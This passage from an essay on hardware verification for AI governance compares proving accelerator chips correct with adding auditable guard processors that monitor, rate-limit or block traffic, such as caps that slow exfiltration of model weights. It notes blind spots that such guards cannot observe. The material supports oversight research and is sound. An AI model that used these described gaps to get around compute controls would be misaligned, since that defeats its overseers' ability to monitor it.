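Harack and colleagues also describe a political obstacle to verifying leading-edge chips. Rival states would probably have to build the chips together, but joint production could expose trade secrets that companies such as TSMC and Nvidia depend on. Simpler chips with larger features can be easier to inspect after manufacture, but they perform worse. The limits of such inspection are still unclear, and Harack and colleagues recommend more research on them.

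### Proving the accelerator or proving a guard

Petrie and Aarne avoid much of this problem by leaving the accelerator untrusted. Their proposal, FlexHEG, adds a small auditable processor next to it and protects both with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the strongest version, an "interlock" sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so the small processor can monitor or block everything that passes. Sequestered Encryption also concentrates trust in one small unit.

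The advantages of a guard are mainly practical. Its design can be public because it contains few trade secrets, and one design could work with several brands of accelerator. A guard could also be deployed sooner than changes inside the accelerators, because it could replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with such changes would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Three guards from different manufacturers could run the same checks and take a majority vote, which would make hidden backdoors less useful.

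Some guards would be very easy to verify. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, want hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave the area where a laboratory keeps its model weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to leave. The proof would have to show that a byte counter works and that nothing can bypass it, whatever the data contain.

A guard could also send messages of fixed size at fixed times, which would enforce the fixed delay described earlier as a remedy for zero skipping. Every job would still have to meet its deadline.

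A guard that does more is harder to verify. Petrie and Aarne would like theirs to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. This takes about half a percent of the chip's computing power, far more than the small RISC-V cores in the µCFI proofs can provide. A guard that reads a message to decide whether to block it is also designed to let data affect its control flow. The claim to be proved has to allow that decision and rule out any other effect of the message's contents.

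The guard can check only the data that passes through it. An H100 accelerator exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection towards the wider network. A guard on the slowest link is the easiest to build, but it can't detect whether a prompt has changed an address in the accelerator's own memory. It also can't stop one customer's data from delaying another customer's job on the same chip.

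Those cases are the reason to prove the accelerator itself. A complete proof would cover its internal addresses and schedules, so the operator would not have to detect violations afterwards. But the proof requires access to the RTL, new work for each chip generation, and some evidence that the physical chip matches the RTL.

A guard is currently the more realistic option for an outside party, because it requires neither access to a closed design nor an inspection of billions of transistors. Manufacturers can do more. They could start with a proof for the DMA engines, queues and sequencers, which would cover much of what a guard can't observe. The two approaches also support each other. If a proof shows that a job always takes the same number of cycles, the guard's deadline can be based on that number. A guard that admits only approved kernels also reduces the number of programs the hardware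 proof must cover.

### A record for the reviewer

Whoever receives a proof needs enough information to see which of these layers it covers. The example in this table is an imaginary chip that contains the fixed-time dot-product unit:

| Entry | Example | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Weights and activations never affect index, busy or done | Do the sinks include every address and signal that matters to the user? |
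| Design version | Fixed-time version, with a cryptographic hash of the RTL and all build options | Did the factory receive this version, and do customers run it in this mode? |
| Assumptions | Reset, start and length agree; test mode is off; the unit has full power | Who makes each assumption true, and how can others check? |
| Permitted flows | None | If there are any, how much can they reveal, and who can trigger them? |
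| Tool result | Proof for all cycles, with the invariant attached | Did a second tool check the invariant, and did the tests for an empty proof succeed? |
| Unproved parts | Host driver, kernels, DRAM, power controller | Which of these handle untrusted data or can change the chip's settings? |
| Link to the physical chip | Equivalence check from RTL to netlist; 300 of 10,000 chips scanned, with no alterations found | Who compared the netlist with the layout, and could a single altered chip cause the harm? |
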